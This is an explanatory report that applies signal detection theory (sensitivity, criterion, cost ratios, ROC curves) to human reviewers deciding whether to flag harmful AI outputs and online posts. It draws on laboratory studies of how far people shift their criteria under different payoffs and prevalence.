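# Human Reviewers' Decision Thresholds for Flagging Harmful AI Outputs

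## What reviewers do and how signal detection theory describes a flag

A reviewer's decision threshold is the amount of evidence of harm they require before flagging an item (marking it as harmful, whatever action follows). A reviewer with a higher threshold flags fewer harmless items but lets more harmful ones pass. Psychologists study this trade-off with signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence. The theory separates the threshold from the ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones, which people easily confuse with it.

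Moderators of online posts are the largest and best-documented group of reviewers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has for years relied on tens of thousands of contract workers in countries including India, Spain and the Philippines, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026). They check content that may break Meta's rules on matters such as hate speech, harassment and fraud. Safety staff at AI companies read conversations between users and chatbots that an automated system has selected. In red-teaming, a red team writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers from a model, and red-team reviewers and paid annotators decide whether each answer counts as harmful.

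Platforms are now handing much of the moderators' work to software. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that language models have taken over roughly half of Meta's human review requests, with a target above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports a similar move at TikTok. Meta intends people to keep the complex cases. If that happens, reviewers will be left with the items where harmful and harmless look most alike, and results from earlier moderation work may overstate how well today's reviewers can tell them apart.

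### Policy lines, classifier cut-offs and personal thresholds

People in this field use "threshold" for several things. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper by Facebook researchers, describes an anti-bullying system that includes all of them. The company's written policy defines the line between bullying and permitted rudeness. A classifier, a program that scores each post for how likely it is to break the policy, triggers removal or human review when the score passes a cut-off. The human labeler who then reads the post needs a certain amount of evidence before calling it a violation. Researchers have to infer this requirement from the labeler's decisions, whereas an engineer can look up the classifier's cut-off. From here on, "threshold" means this personal requirement for evidence unless the text says otherwise.

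A change in the policy line can look like a change in the people or programs that apply it. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the verdicts of four language models with labels based on separate written rules, including one about harmful content on the surface of a text and one about harmful intent. Recall, the share of harmful items that a model catches, was consistently high under the surface rule and dropped substantially under the intent rule on two of the datasets. Something similar would happen to a human reviewer whose employer narrowed the policy while the reviewer carried on as before. Some correct flags would turn into errors on paper, although the reviewer still demanded the same evidence. (In that paper "criterion" means the written rule. In signal detection theory it means the person's own cut.)

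### Four outcomes and two overlapping curves

Every decision to flag or not to flag has one of four outcomes.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless item | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of harmful items that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items flagged. These two rates determine the rest of the table, since a reviewer who flags 80% of harmful items misses the other 20%. Filling in the table requires knowing which items are actually harmful. *Fairness On The Ground* uses the judgments of an expert in the written policy, who reviews a subset of the posts again, as this reference standard. Reviewers of AI outputs need an equivalent standard, and where experts disagree about what counts as harm, the hit and false-alarm rates depend on which expert's judgment is used.

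Signal detection theory supposes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of harm, which can be placed on a single scale from weak to strong. Harmful items produce stronger evidence on average, but a threat in unfamiliar slang may produce very little, and a novelist's harmless question about poisons may produce a good deal. Plotting how often each amount of evidence occurs therefore gives two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless items and one for harmful items. In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same spread. The reviewer flags every item whose evidence exceeds a cutoff called the criterion. Harmful items below the criterion are misses, and harmless items above it are false alarms. Because the curves overlap, no criterion eliminates both errors, and moving it to reduce one increases the other.

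The scale of evidence is a modelling device, and *Fairness On The Ground* notes that labelers could not report a numerical threshold if asked. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the oversight of AI systems in a similar way, with overseers gathering cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. Their framework is conceptual, so it gives a reason to apply the model to people who check AI outputs but does not measure their thresholds.

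Signal detection theory grew out of wartime radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen was a plane. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, place that work between 1938 and 1945. In the 1950s Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall, of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors. According to Acoustics Today (2021), their colleague Spike Tanner, with John Swets and David Green, applied the ideas to psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Green and Swets published their book on the theory in 1966. The entry on signal detection theory in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, traces the underlying idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels slightly different each time a person lifts it because of random noise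 in the nervous system.

### Calculating sensitivity and the criterion

Sensitivity, with the symbol d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A c of zero puts the cut exactly at the midpoint, a positive c means that the reviewer demands more evidence, and a negative c means that the reviewer demands less. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the standard formulas, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

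d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

Suppose reviewer A flags 80% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. The peaks are a little over two standard deviations apart, and reviewer A's cut is about a fifth of a standard deviation above the midpoint.

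The same cut can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more probable the evidence at the cut is for a harmful item than for a harmless one. When the curves have equal spread, β = exp(c × d′), the formula in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of people who sort images into hazardous and safe. A reviewer with a β above 1 leans towards not flagging, and one with a β below 1 leans towards flagging. Reviewer A's β is about 1.6.

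The probability that an item at reviewer A's cut is harmful depends on both β and prevalence, p, the share of reviewed items that are harmful. If p is 10%, the odds of harm before anyone reads the item are 1 to 9. At reviewer A's cut, where β is 1.6, the evidence raises those odds to 1.6 to 9, a probability of about 15%. So a reviewer who looks strict by the measure c may still flag items that are probably harmless. Whether 15% is a sensible threshold for flagging depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

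### Why accuracy misleads

Reviewer A has two colleagues, B and C. Reviewer B flags 90% of harmful items and 20% of harmless ones. Reviewer C flags 45% of harmful items and 15% of harmless ones. Each of the three reads 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 89% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
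| B | 90 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 81% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| C | 45 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 81% | 0.91 | 0.58 |

Reviewer B separates harmful from harmless items exactly as well as reviewer A does but flags on less evidence, whereas reviewer C has trouble telling them apart. A manager who saw only the accuracy figures would miss this difference and conclude that B and C are equally weak. Training in what harmful items look like might help reviewer C. If reviewer B's flagging is a problem at all, B needs a different instruction about when to flag. The ranking by accuracy also depends on the mix of items. If half the items were harmful, reviewers A and B would both score 85%, and if 900 of the 1,000 were harmful, reviewer B would score 89% and reviewer A 81%.

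OECS gives a similar example from a memory test in which people say whether they have seen a face before. One participant scores 84% and another 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0. The lower scorer says "old" far more readily and so wrongly claims to recognise half of the new faces. Such differences are common. Wichchukit and O'Mahony note that the criterion varies between food tasters and over time within one taster.

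An accuracy figure alone may not show whether moderation software has higher sensitivity than human reviewers or just a lower threshold for flagging. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports Meta's claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more actual violations, along with staff complaints that the systems take down posts they should leave up. If "mistakes" means harmless posts removed, and humans and software judged the same posts, then the software has higher sensitivity, because a lower threshold alone would have raised both hits and false alarms. But if "mistakes" also includes misses, a lower threshold alone could produce both improvements, provided that most of the extra posts it catches are harmful. Deciding between these explanations would require separate hit and false-alarm rates.

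A reviewer may also miss a harmful item for either of two reasons: they noticed nothing wrong, or they noticed something but applied a strict criterion for flagging it. Nartker and colleagues gave people a demanding visual task and asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. In one experiment, 71% of people shown an extra object said yes, as did about 7% of those shown none. Each person answered only once, so the researchers pooled the answers as if they came from a single observer and found a c of 0.45, a strict criterion. In another experiment, 63.6% of the people who denied noticing anything correctly said which side a line had appeared on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. As a group, then, people who answered "no" had taken in more than they reported. Inspecting a conversation log is very different from looking at shapes on a screen, but the study gives a reason not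 to assume that a reviewer who passed over a harmful item saw nothing wrong with it.

### What moves the numbers besides the reviewer

The calculation does not work when a reviewer catches all 25 harmful items in a sample, because z is infinite for a hit rate of 100%. Researchers usually replace such a rate with (n − 0.5)/n, here 98%, but the resulting estimate rests on very few items. The calculation also assumes that the two curves have equal spread, and according to OECS, real data often depart from this assumption.

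Easy items are a more serious problem for comparing reviewers across workplaces. *Fairness On The Ground* points out that most posts are obviously harmless, such as "Happy birthday!", and that these posts lower the false-alarm rate. Adding 900 birthday greetings to reviewer A's pile, none of which reviewer A flags, halves the false-alarm rate to 5%. The formulas now give a d′ of 2.49 and a c of 0.40. Reviewer A appears both more perceptive and more reluctant to flag, despite having treated every doubtful item exactly as before. Two bell curves cannot represent a pile of obviously harmless, obviously harmful and ambiguous posts, and the paper acknowledges that its estimates are inaccurate in that case. The same caution applies to comparing a moderator's queue with a set of red-team outputs, because the proportion of easy items may be quite different.

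Signal strength, meaning how clearly harmful the harmful items are, also affects both d′ and c. Wichchukit and O'Mahony give the example of a taster who correctly identifies 68% of slightly rancid food samples and wrongly calls 30% of the fresh ones rancid. When the rancid samples become a little more rancid, the taster catches 80% of them, with false alarms still at 30%. By the formulas above, d′ rises from 0.99 to 1.37, as it should. But c also changes, from 0.03 to −0.16, even though the taster has not moved the cut relative to the fresh samples. It changes because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which now lies at a higher level of evidence. *Fairness On The Ground* instead measures the cut from the peak of the harmless curve, and on that scale the taster's cut stays at 0.52. So c can drop when harm becomes easier to see, even if the person still demands the same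 amount of evidence.

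## The cost-benefit optimum and how varying signal strength tests it

To judge reviewer A's threshold of about 15%, we need a cost ratio, k, which is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Given k, prevalence and sensitivity, we can use signal detection theory to find the optimal criterion, the cutoff with the best average result over many decisions.

### From the cost of an error to the best cut

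Take a single item that has a probability q of being harmful. Count a false alarm as 1 unit of cost and a miss as k units. Flagging the item wastes 1 unit if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is 1 − q. Passing it costs k units if it is harmful, so the expected cost of passing is qk. Flagging is cheaper when qk is larger than 1 − q, which rearranges to

q > 1/(1 + k)

The right-hand side is the probability threshold. If a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, the reviewer should flag any output with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being harmful. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

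*Fairness On The Ground* applies the same rule to a doctor who regards an untreated cancer as four times worse than needless chemotherapy, which makes the threshold 20%. Count each case of needless chemotherapy as one unit of harm. Of ten patients with a 10% risk, one has cancer, so treating all ten causes nine units of harm and treating none causes four. Of eight patients with a 25% risk, two have cancer, so treating all eight causes six units and treating none causes eight. The doctor should therefore treat only the higher-risk group. The threshold does not depend on how common the cancer is, because each patient's risk already reflects that. If the cancer became rarer, fewer patients would exceed 20%.

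A reviewer has evidence to go on, and the threshold has to be translated into an amount of evidence. The odds of harm at the cut are the prior odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio β. At the best cut these odds must equal 1/k, the odds that correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + k). Solving for β gives

β = ((1 − p)/p) × (1/k)

Since β = exp(c × d′) when the two curves have equal spread, the optimal criterion is

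c = ln β / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rarer harm pushes the criterion up and costlier misses push it down. Higher sensitivity brings it closer to zero from either side.

### Four payoffs instead of one ratio

Correct decisions can have value too. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, write out the expected value of a cut with a separate payoff for each of the four outcomes. With h for a hit, m for a miss, a for a false alarm and j for a correct rejection, and with H and F again for the hit and false-alarm rates, it is

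p × [hH + m(1 − H)] + (1 − p) × [aF + j(1 − F)]

Raising the cut slightly turns a few hits into misses, each at a loss of h − m, and a few false alarms into correct rejections, each at a gain of j − a. The best cut is where the losses and gains balance:

β = ((1 − p)/p) × (j − a)/(h − m)

Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, trace this formula to a 1954 paper by Tanner and Swets. When correct decisions also count, k must equal (h − m)/(j − a), the difference in value between catching and missing a harmful item divided by the difference in value between passing and flagging a harmless one.

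Comparing only the penalties for errors can put the best criterion far from its true value. In one of Lynn and Barrett's simulations, half the items are targets, d′ is 2, every correct decision earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 15 and a miss loses 1. The 15-to-1 ratio of penalties would put the best c at 1.35. But with either error, the observer also fails to earn the 10 points for a correct decision, so a false alarm leaves the observer 25 points worse off and a miss 11. That ratio is 2.3, which puts the best c at only about 0.4. At that criterion the simulated observer is right 82% of the time and averages 7.5 points per decision. Moving c to zero would raise accuracy to 84% but cut the average to 7.1 points, so an employer who rewarded accuracy would encourage a criterion that earns fewer points.

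Costs may also vary from item to item. Lynn and colleagues use the example of a commuter deciding each morning whether to cycle or drive to show that the best threshold for an average cost differs from the average of the best thresholds for each cost. Suppose a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm for half of the harmful items and 35 times as bad for the other half, and the reviewer cannot tell which are which. If 2% of items are harmful and d′ is 2, the best c for the average k of 20 is 0.45. The best thresholds for the two kinds of item are 1.14 and 0.17, which average 0.65. A safety team that averaged the two thresholds would therefore require too much evidence before flagging an item.

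### A worked example

Suppose 2% of items are harmful and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Then β = 49/20 = 2.45. The table gives the optimum at three levels of sensitivity, with the results for 10,000 items, 200 of them harmful. Flagging nothing would result in a loss of 4,000 units, where one false alarm is a loss of 1 unit.

| d′ | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged items that are harmful | Total cost |
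|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 34.6% | 8.1% | 8% | 3,413 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 71.0% | 7.4% | 16% | 1,885 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 88.5% | 3.6% | 33% | 812 |

The probability threshold is 4.8% in every row. This is the chance that an item right at the cut is harmful. Flagged items as a group are more likely to be harmful than that, but most are still harmless. At a d′ of 1, 92% of a reviewer's flags are wrong even with the best possible threshold for those costs, though a manager who learned this would probably ask for fewer flags.

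The false-alarm rate barely moves between the first two rows and then halves. It would also fall at still lower sensitivity. With a d′ of 0.5, the best reviewer flags about 6% of harmful items and 2% of harmless ones. Without any evidence, an item has a 2% chance of being harmful, which is below the 4.8% threshold, so a reviewer who can barely distinguish harmful items from harmless ones should flag very few. As sensitivity improves, more items have enough evidence to pass the threshold, including some harmless ones. False alarms peak at about 9% near a d′ of 1.3, then decline as the curves for harmful and harmless items separate.

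### The line of optimal response

Lynn and Barrett plot the best c against d′ for one prevalence and one set of payoffs, and call the curve the line of optimal response. β is the same at every point on the line. If β is above 1, the line starts high at low d′ and falls towards zero as d′ increases. If β is below 1, because misses are heavily penalized or harm is common, the line starts far below zero and rises towards it. In one of their examples β is 4.0, and the best c is 0.7 for an observer with a d′ of 2.0 and 1.2 for one with a d′ of 1.1.

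Their everyday example is a person walking barefoot through a cluttered room. In dim light, the person slows down and treats doubtful shapes as obstacles. The number of objects on the floor and the pain of stepping on one haven't changed, but obstacles are harder to tell from clear floor. Locke and Robinson (2021) make the same point in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, where they say that the better the evidence, the more an observer should rely on it and the less on prior odds and payoffs.

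A reviewer's extreme criterion may therefore be a sensible response to poor sensitivity rather than a second fault. A reviewer with poor sensitivity who uses the same c as more perceptive colleagues may be failing to allow for it. Lynn and Barrett measure how well an observer's criterion suits their sensitivity by the distance between the observer's point, given by d′ and c, and the line.

The score is only as accurate as the payoffs used to draw the line. Guedj, Reynaud and colleagues (2019), in *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, applied it to four monkeys that had to touch a target letter and leave other letters alone. The researchers valued each juice reward by how many milliseconds the valve stayed open. They also had to choose a value for the three-second wait that followed an error, and they chose −10. In the condition where a hit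 earned 150 and a correct rejection earned nothing, a value of −50 would have made the optimal β four times as large. Any number assigned to a needless report about a harmless user would be at least as arbitrary, so distance from the line will seldom be a convincing measure for people who review AI outputs.

### Why one condition cannot test optimality

Researchers can also run the formula backwards, from decisions to the cost ratio that would make them optimal:

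k = ((1 − p)/p) / β

Facebook's researchers did this with moderators' decisions. If prevalence is 2%, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who catches 71% of harmful items and flags 7.4% of harmless ones has an implied k of 20. A colleague with the same d′ who catches 64% and flags 5% has an implied k of 13.5. These figures don't show that either reviewer has made a mistake, because each cut is optimal for someone with that k. Any cut is optimal for some k, even that of a reviewer who flags by habit or to meet a quota, so results from a single condition with unknown costs can never be evidence against the claim that reviewers weigh costs and benefits.

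An experimenter who sets the payoffs can at least find that the implied k differs from the official one. But they can't tell from one condition whether the participant misjudged how common the targets are, cares about more than points, or isn't weighing costs at all.

Varying signal strength tests the claim that reviewers maximise expected value. The experimenter keeps prevalence and payoffs fixed and makes the harmful items easier or harder to recognise. A reviewer who maximises expected value will move c, but the implied k must be the same at every level of d′. The experimenter does not need to know k in advance.

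### What other rules predict

A reviewer might hold false alarms at 5% whatever the difficulty, perhaps because a supervisor complains above that level. The cut then stays 1.645 standard deviations above the peak of the harmless curve. At a prevalence of 2%, the implied k is about 16 when d′ is 1, 14 when it is 2 and 32 when it is 3, so no single view of the relative costs would produce this cut at all three levels of d′.

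For comparison, an accuracy maximiser treats all errors as equally bad and flags only items that are more likely than not to be harmful. A probability matcher flags as many items as are harmful, here 2%.

| Rule | c at d′ = 1, 2, 3 | Implied k at d′ = 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value with k = 20 | 0.90, 0.45, 0.30 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Hold false alarms at 5% | 1.14, 0.64, 0.14 | 15.6, 13.5, 31.7 |
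| Maximise accuracy | 3.89, 1.95, 1.30 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Match flags to prevalence | 1.60, 1.25, 1.00 | 9.8, 4.0, 2.5 |

c falls as d′ rises under all of these rules, so finding only that people lowered their criterion when harm became easier to see does little to show which rule they follow. For the reviewer with the fixed 5% rate, as for the taster of rancid food, c drops even though the cut has not moved relative to the harmless items.

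The choice of signal strengths also affects how easily the test can detect departures from the optimum. As d′ rises from 1 to 2, the implied k of the reviewer with the fixed false-alarm rate falls only from 15.6 to 13.5. If a reviewer judged 10,000 items at each level, 200 of them harmful, that difference would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is hard to tell from no change. Between a d′ of 2 and a d′ of 3, the difference would be nearly five standard errors. Researchers who tested only the two lower levels could therefore conclude that reviewers maximise expected value when they actually hold false alarms constant. The probability matcher is much easier to detect, since the implied k falls by more than half between the same two levels.

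Total cost would be a poor substitute for measuring the cut. With a true k of 20, holding false alarms at 5% costs only 1% to 4% more than the optimum at each of the three levels. A reviewer would hardly learn from ordinary experience that the rule was wrong, nor could an experimenter easily detect the error from a score in points.

Weighting misses more heavily gives a sharper test. With a k of 100 and the same prevalence, β is 0.49 and the optimal c is −0.71, −0.36 and −0.24 at the three sensitivity levels. The optimal c now rises with sensitivity, whereas c still falls for a reviewer with any fixed false-alarm rate. The optimal false-alarm rate drops from 58% to 26% to 10%, so even the two lower levels clearly distinguish the two kinds of reviewer.

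The same contrast helps interpret data that Lynn and Barrett reanalysed, in which people judged whether scowling faces were angry. One group faced rare targets and the other costly misses, and in both groups people with lower sensitivity had more extreme criteria. A fixed false-alarm rate would have produced the same pattern in the group with rare targets but the opposite pattern in the group with costly misses, so the second group provides better evidence that people allow for their own sensitivity. However, people who differed in sensitivity may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the points. Changing signal strength for the same person avoids that problem.

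### What a constant cost ratio leaves open

The accuracy maximiser passes the test, with an implied k of 1 at every level. A reviewer who applies the cost-benefit rule with a wrong idea of prevalence also passes. If their actual k is 20 and they think that 1% of items are harmful when 2% are, their implied k will be about 10 at every level. The test can show that a reviewer's cuts are consistent with one another, but varying signal strength cannot separate k from the reviewer's belief about prevalence, because the two enter the formula only as a product.

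A reviewer can also consistently move the criterion too little. Locke and Robinson define conservatism as placing c between zero and the optimum, which this report calls insufficient adjustment. In the example, a reviewer who always moves c exactly halfway from zero to the optimum has an implied k of about 31 at every level. The word "conservatism" can mislead here because the optimum lies above zero, so a reviewer who stops short of it flags too many items.

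To detect these cases, the experimenter must also change the payoffs or the prevalence and check whether reviewers' thresholds shift accordingly. A reviewer who maximises accuracy, for instance, ignores a change in payoffs but adjusts fully to a change in prevalence.

Failing the test is not quite conclusive either. Lynn and colleagues propose a version of the theory in which people weight probabilities subjectively, as in prospect theory, where people overweight small probabilities. If reviewers weighted the chances of a hit or a false alarm this way, the implied k would generally vary with d′ even if they were maximising something. Failing the test would therefore rule out only the plain version of the theory, with fixed costs and undistorted probabilities.

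### When difficulties are mixed

All of this assumes that the reviewer knows at least roughly how hard the current items are. If an experimenter shuffles clear and subtle items together, the reviewer has only the evidence from each item and can apply only one threshold. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* describes a monkey's decisions as using one threshold for every signal strength, with a larger reward for one answer shifting it relative to all of them at once.

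The harmless items in such a mixture have no signal strength, so there is just one false-alarm rate. If the harmful items come in equal numbers from the three levels in the example, the best single cut gives a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. If the experimenter afterwards sorts the harmful items by level and calculates c for each, the values are 1.08, 0.58 and 0.08, and the implied k is about 17, 15 and 39. A reviewer using this best cut would therefore look almost exactly like one who holds false alarms at 5%. So the test requires separate blocks of easy and hard items, each with its own harmless items, and reviewers who know which block they are in.

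Separate blocks do not remove every influence of earlier items. In *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics*, Alves-Pinto, Sollini and Sumner (2012) had ferrets detect tones in noise under two procedures that presented different sets of signal levels within a session. Sensitivity was the same under both, but the animals' decisions depended on which levels a session contained. The criterion also varied from trial to trial, and a "yes" was more likely after a correct rejection than after a hit. A person who moves from a block of blatant items to a block of subtle ones may likewise need time to adjust, so the experimenter should allow practice before counting decisions.

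The time spent on an item can also indicate its difficulty. *Of monkeys and men* (Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues, 2015) reviews models in which evidence builds up until it reaches a bound and triggers a decision. This takes longer when the signal is weak, so elapsed time is a clue that the signal is weak, and some models let the bound fall as time passes. The evidence that people and monkeys lower their bounds this way is uneven and depends on factors such as how much practice they have had. The bound in these models governs how long somebody keeps looking and is different from c. But a reviewer with unlimited reading time could use the time already spent to judge difficulty, and then neither the one-cut model nor the separate-block model would describe the decisions well. Fixing the reading time, or at least recording it, would help.

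### Clearer harm may be worse harm

A laboratory experiment can set the same penalty for missing a faint tone as for missing a loud one, but harmful AI outputs differ in how bad they are to miss. A complete set of instructions for making a poison is easier to recognise as harmful than a vague hint, and it is also worse to let through. A reviewer who rightly gave more weight to missing the instructions would have a higher implied k for clear items than for subtle ones, and the test would wrongly count this against them.

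An experimenter could reduce the problem by varying how hard the harm is to notice while keeping the harm itself the same, for example by placing the same dangerous passage in a short answer or deep in a long one. The experimenter should also tell reviewers the share of harmful items in each block. Otherwise, reviewers who expect subtle harm to be rarer than blatant harm will set different thresholds between blocks for a reason unrelated to costs.

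### Unequal spread and the ROC curve

The formula c = ln β / d′ also assumes that the two curves have equal spread. Harmful items may well vary more than harmless ones, since they range from explicit threats to hints that only an expert would catch. As *Fairness On The Ground* notes, equal spread guarantees that more evidence always means a higher probability of harm. With unequal spread, the best cut moves, and more evidence can mean a lower probability of harm in the far tails.

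Suppose that the harmful curve is 1.5 times as wide as the harmless one, and that their peaks are two standard deviations apart, measured on the harmless curve. With β still at 2.45, the best cut is 1.63 standard deviations above the harmless peak, compared with 1.45 under equal spread, and gives 60% hits and 5.1% false alarms. An analyst who put these rates into the equal-spread formulas would get an implied k of 13.3, although the reviewer is applying a k of 20 perfectly. The implied k is always too low by a factor equal to the ratio of the harmful spread to the harmless one, which here gives 20/1.5 = 13.3.

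This matters little for the signal-strength test as long as the ratio is the same at every signal level, because the implied k is then wrong by the same factor each time and stays constant. But if the ratio grew from 1.1 for the subtlest items to 1.5 for the clearest, a perfect reviewer's implied k would fall from 18 to 13, and the experimenter might reject the right explanation.

Graded ratings can reveal the spreads. The reviewer rates each item as certainly harmless, probably harmless, probably harmful or certainly harmful, instead of answering yes or no. Each boundary between neighbouring ratings acts as a cut with its own hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and four ratings give three points on it. For the unequal curves above, the three boundaries might give hit rates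 of 37%, 63% and 84% with false-alarm rates of 0.6%, 6.7% and 31%. The function z converts the hit rates to −0.33, 0.33 and 1, and the false-alarm rates to −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5. Plotted against each other, the converted rates form a line with a slope of two thirds. The slope would be 1 if the spreads were equal, and a slope of two thirds means that the harmful curve is 1.5 times as wide as the harmless one.

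The ROC curve also shows the optimum without any formula for the shape of the underlying distributions. Its slope at each point is the likelihood ratio at that cut. With a prevalence of 2% and a k of 20, a rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate does as much harm as a rise of 2.45 points in the hit rate prevents. The reviewer should keep lowering the cut while each added point of false alarms brings more than 2.45 points of hits, and stop where the slope equals 2.45.

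Ratings cannot replace the decision to flag, however. Rating an item "probably harmful" has no consequences, but flagging it does, so a reviewer may require more or less evidence to flag an item than to give it that rating. An experiment therefore needs the ratings to draw the curve and the actual flags to find where the reviewer operates on it.

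## Laboratory experiments with known payoffs

Laboratory experimenters can set the payoffs and the prevalence, work out each participant's optimal criterion from their d′, and compare it with the criterion they actually use. Participants usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Green and Swets described this pattern in their 1966 book, and psychologists still disagree about its cause.

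These experiments use dots, tones and faces rather than harmful text. Participants often choose between two answers, such as left and right, instead of flagging or passing an item. The calculation is the same, and c measures how strongly a person favours one answer.

### How far people fall short

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) recruited 319 people online. Two squares, one with 100 dots and one with 85, appeared for 300 milliseconds, and participants chose the one with more dots. In the reward conditions, a cue showed which side would earn 3 points for a correct answer and which would earn 1; wrong answers earned nothing. In the expectation conditions, the cue showed which side was three times as likely to be correct. Each kind of cue came before the squares in one condition and after them in another. A fifth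 condition had no cue, and participants reported whether they were at least 75% sure of their answer. Participants received no feedback on their accuracy after each trial.

Three-to-one rewards, three-to-one odds and a 75% confidence requirement each put the optimal cutoff at a likelihood ratio of 3. The table gives the median criteria for cues favouring each side, ignoring the sign. Each median comes from 169 to 196 people.

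| Condition | Optimal c | Observed c | Observed as share of optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation cue before | 0.76 and 0.79 | 0.58 and 0.55 | 76% and 70% |
| Expectation cue after | 0.95 and 0.91 | 0.75 and 0.67 | 79% and 74% |
| Reward cue before | 0.69 and 0.67 | 0.19 and 0.23 | 28% and 34% |
| Reward cue after | 0.73 and 0.74 | 0.30 and 0.23 | 41% and 31% |
| Confidence report | 2.00 and 2.22 | 0.73 and 0.82 | 37% and 37% |

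People fell short of the optimum in all five conditions. The gap in the confidence condition is large partly because measured sensitivity was low there. An optimum of 2.00 corresponds to a d′ of only 0.55, compared with about 1.6 in the reward conditions. Despite this gap, people on average moved the criterion further in the confidence condition than in any other.

The interpretation of the expectation results depends on whether the announced or the actual odds are used as the standard. Participants heard "3 times more likely", but the cue was right on only 66% of trials, or odds of about 2 to 1. At those odds the optimal criteria would be between 0.46 and 0.57, and participants shifted theirs slightly further than that. However, they had no feedback to reveal the actual odds, and their criteria were the same in both halves of the experiment, so the announced odds seem the fairer standard.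 In the reward conditions, which don't have this ambiguity, participants behaved as if the better-paid answer were worth about one and a half times as much as the other, when it was worth three times as much.

The shortfall can be far larger when the evidence is weak. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (Kantner, Vettel and Miller, 2015), students saw 70 computer-generated people and then tried to pick them out from others who looked almost identical. Half of the people in each test had appeared before, and average d′ was about 0.15. In one task, each correct answer earned 10 cents. In some blocks a miss lost 20 cents and a false alarm lost nothing, and in other blocks the penalties were reversed.

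With a d′ of 0.15, the optimal c when misses are costly is about −7, which in practice means calling everyone "old". Students without feedback had an average c of about −0.55 and missed 28% to 29% of the people they had studied. Those given feedback after every answer reached about −0.9 and still missed 19% to 20%. Calling everyone "old" would have earned an average of 5 cents per decision. Judging by their error rates, the students without feedback earned roughly half that.

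### Changing the signal strength

Kantner and colleagues' students fell much further short than the people judging dots, which suggests that people make too little allowance for weak evidence, but the two groups also did very different tasks. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* allows a better comparison because it varied each participant's sensitivity. Participants had to respond within 250 milliseconds of a "go" signal that came early or late, and one answer earned twice as much as the other.

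At the earliest response signals, participants had not had time to see anything useful. Their d′ was zero, so the best policy was always to give the better-paid answer. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* reports that they favoured that answer more than at later signals, but much less than they should have. At the latest signals, they fell only slightly short of the optimum. The reward ratio implied by their decisions was therefore close to 2 at long delays. It dropped to 1 at the shortest, because any finite criterion has a β of 1 when d′ is zero. Someone maximising expected value would have had the same implied ratio at every delay. Time pressure may explain some of the shortfall, and reviewers reading a conversation are less rushed.

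The same paper describes Feng and colleagues' analysis of two monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots for one or two drops of juice. Easy and hard trials came in random order. Both monkeys set criteria that were close to optimal for the mixture, though very slightly too far towards the larger reward. Strong motivation and feedback on every trial may have helped them. Because the trials were mixed, the monkeys needed only one criterion, so this result does not show whether they would have adjusted it if easy and hard trials had come in separate blocks.

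Alves-Pinto and colleagues trained ferrets to detect tones, and in some sessions kept the tones at a fixed level. Correct "yes" and "no" responses earned the same amount of water, and a tone was present on half of the trials, so the best policy at every level was to respond "yes" about half the time. The ferrets did this when the tones were easy to hear, but when the tones were faint they responded "yes" less often than they should have, and their behaviour varied more between sessions. They had trained on loud tones, for which a high threshold is appropriate, and may not have lowered it enough for faint ones.

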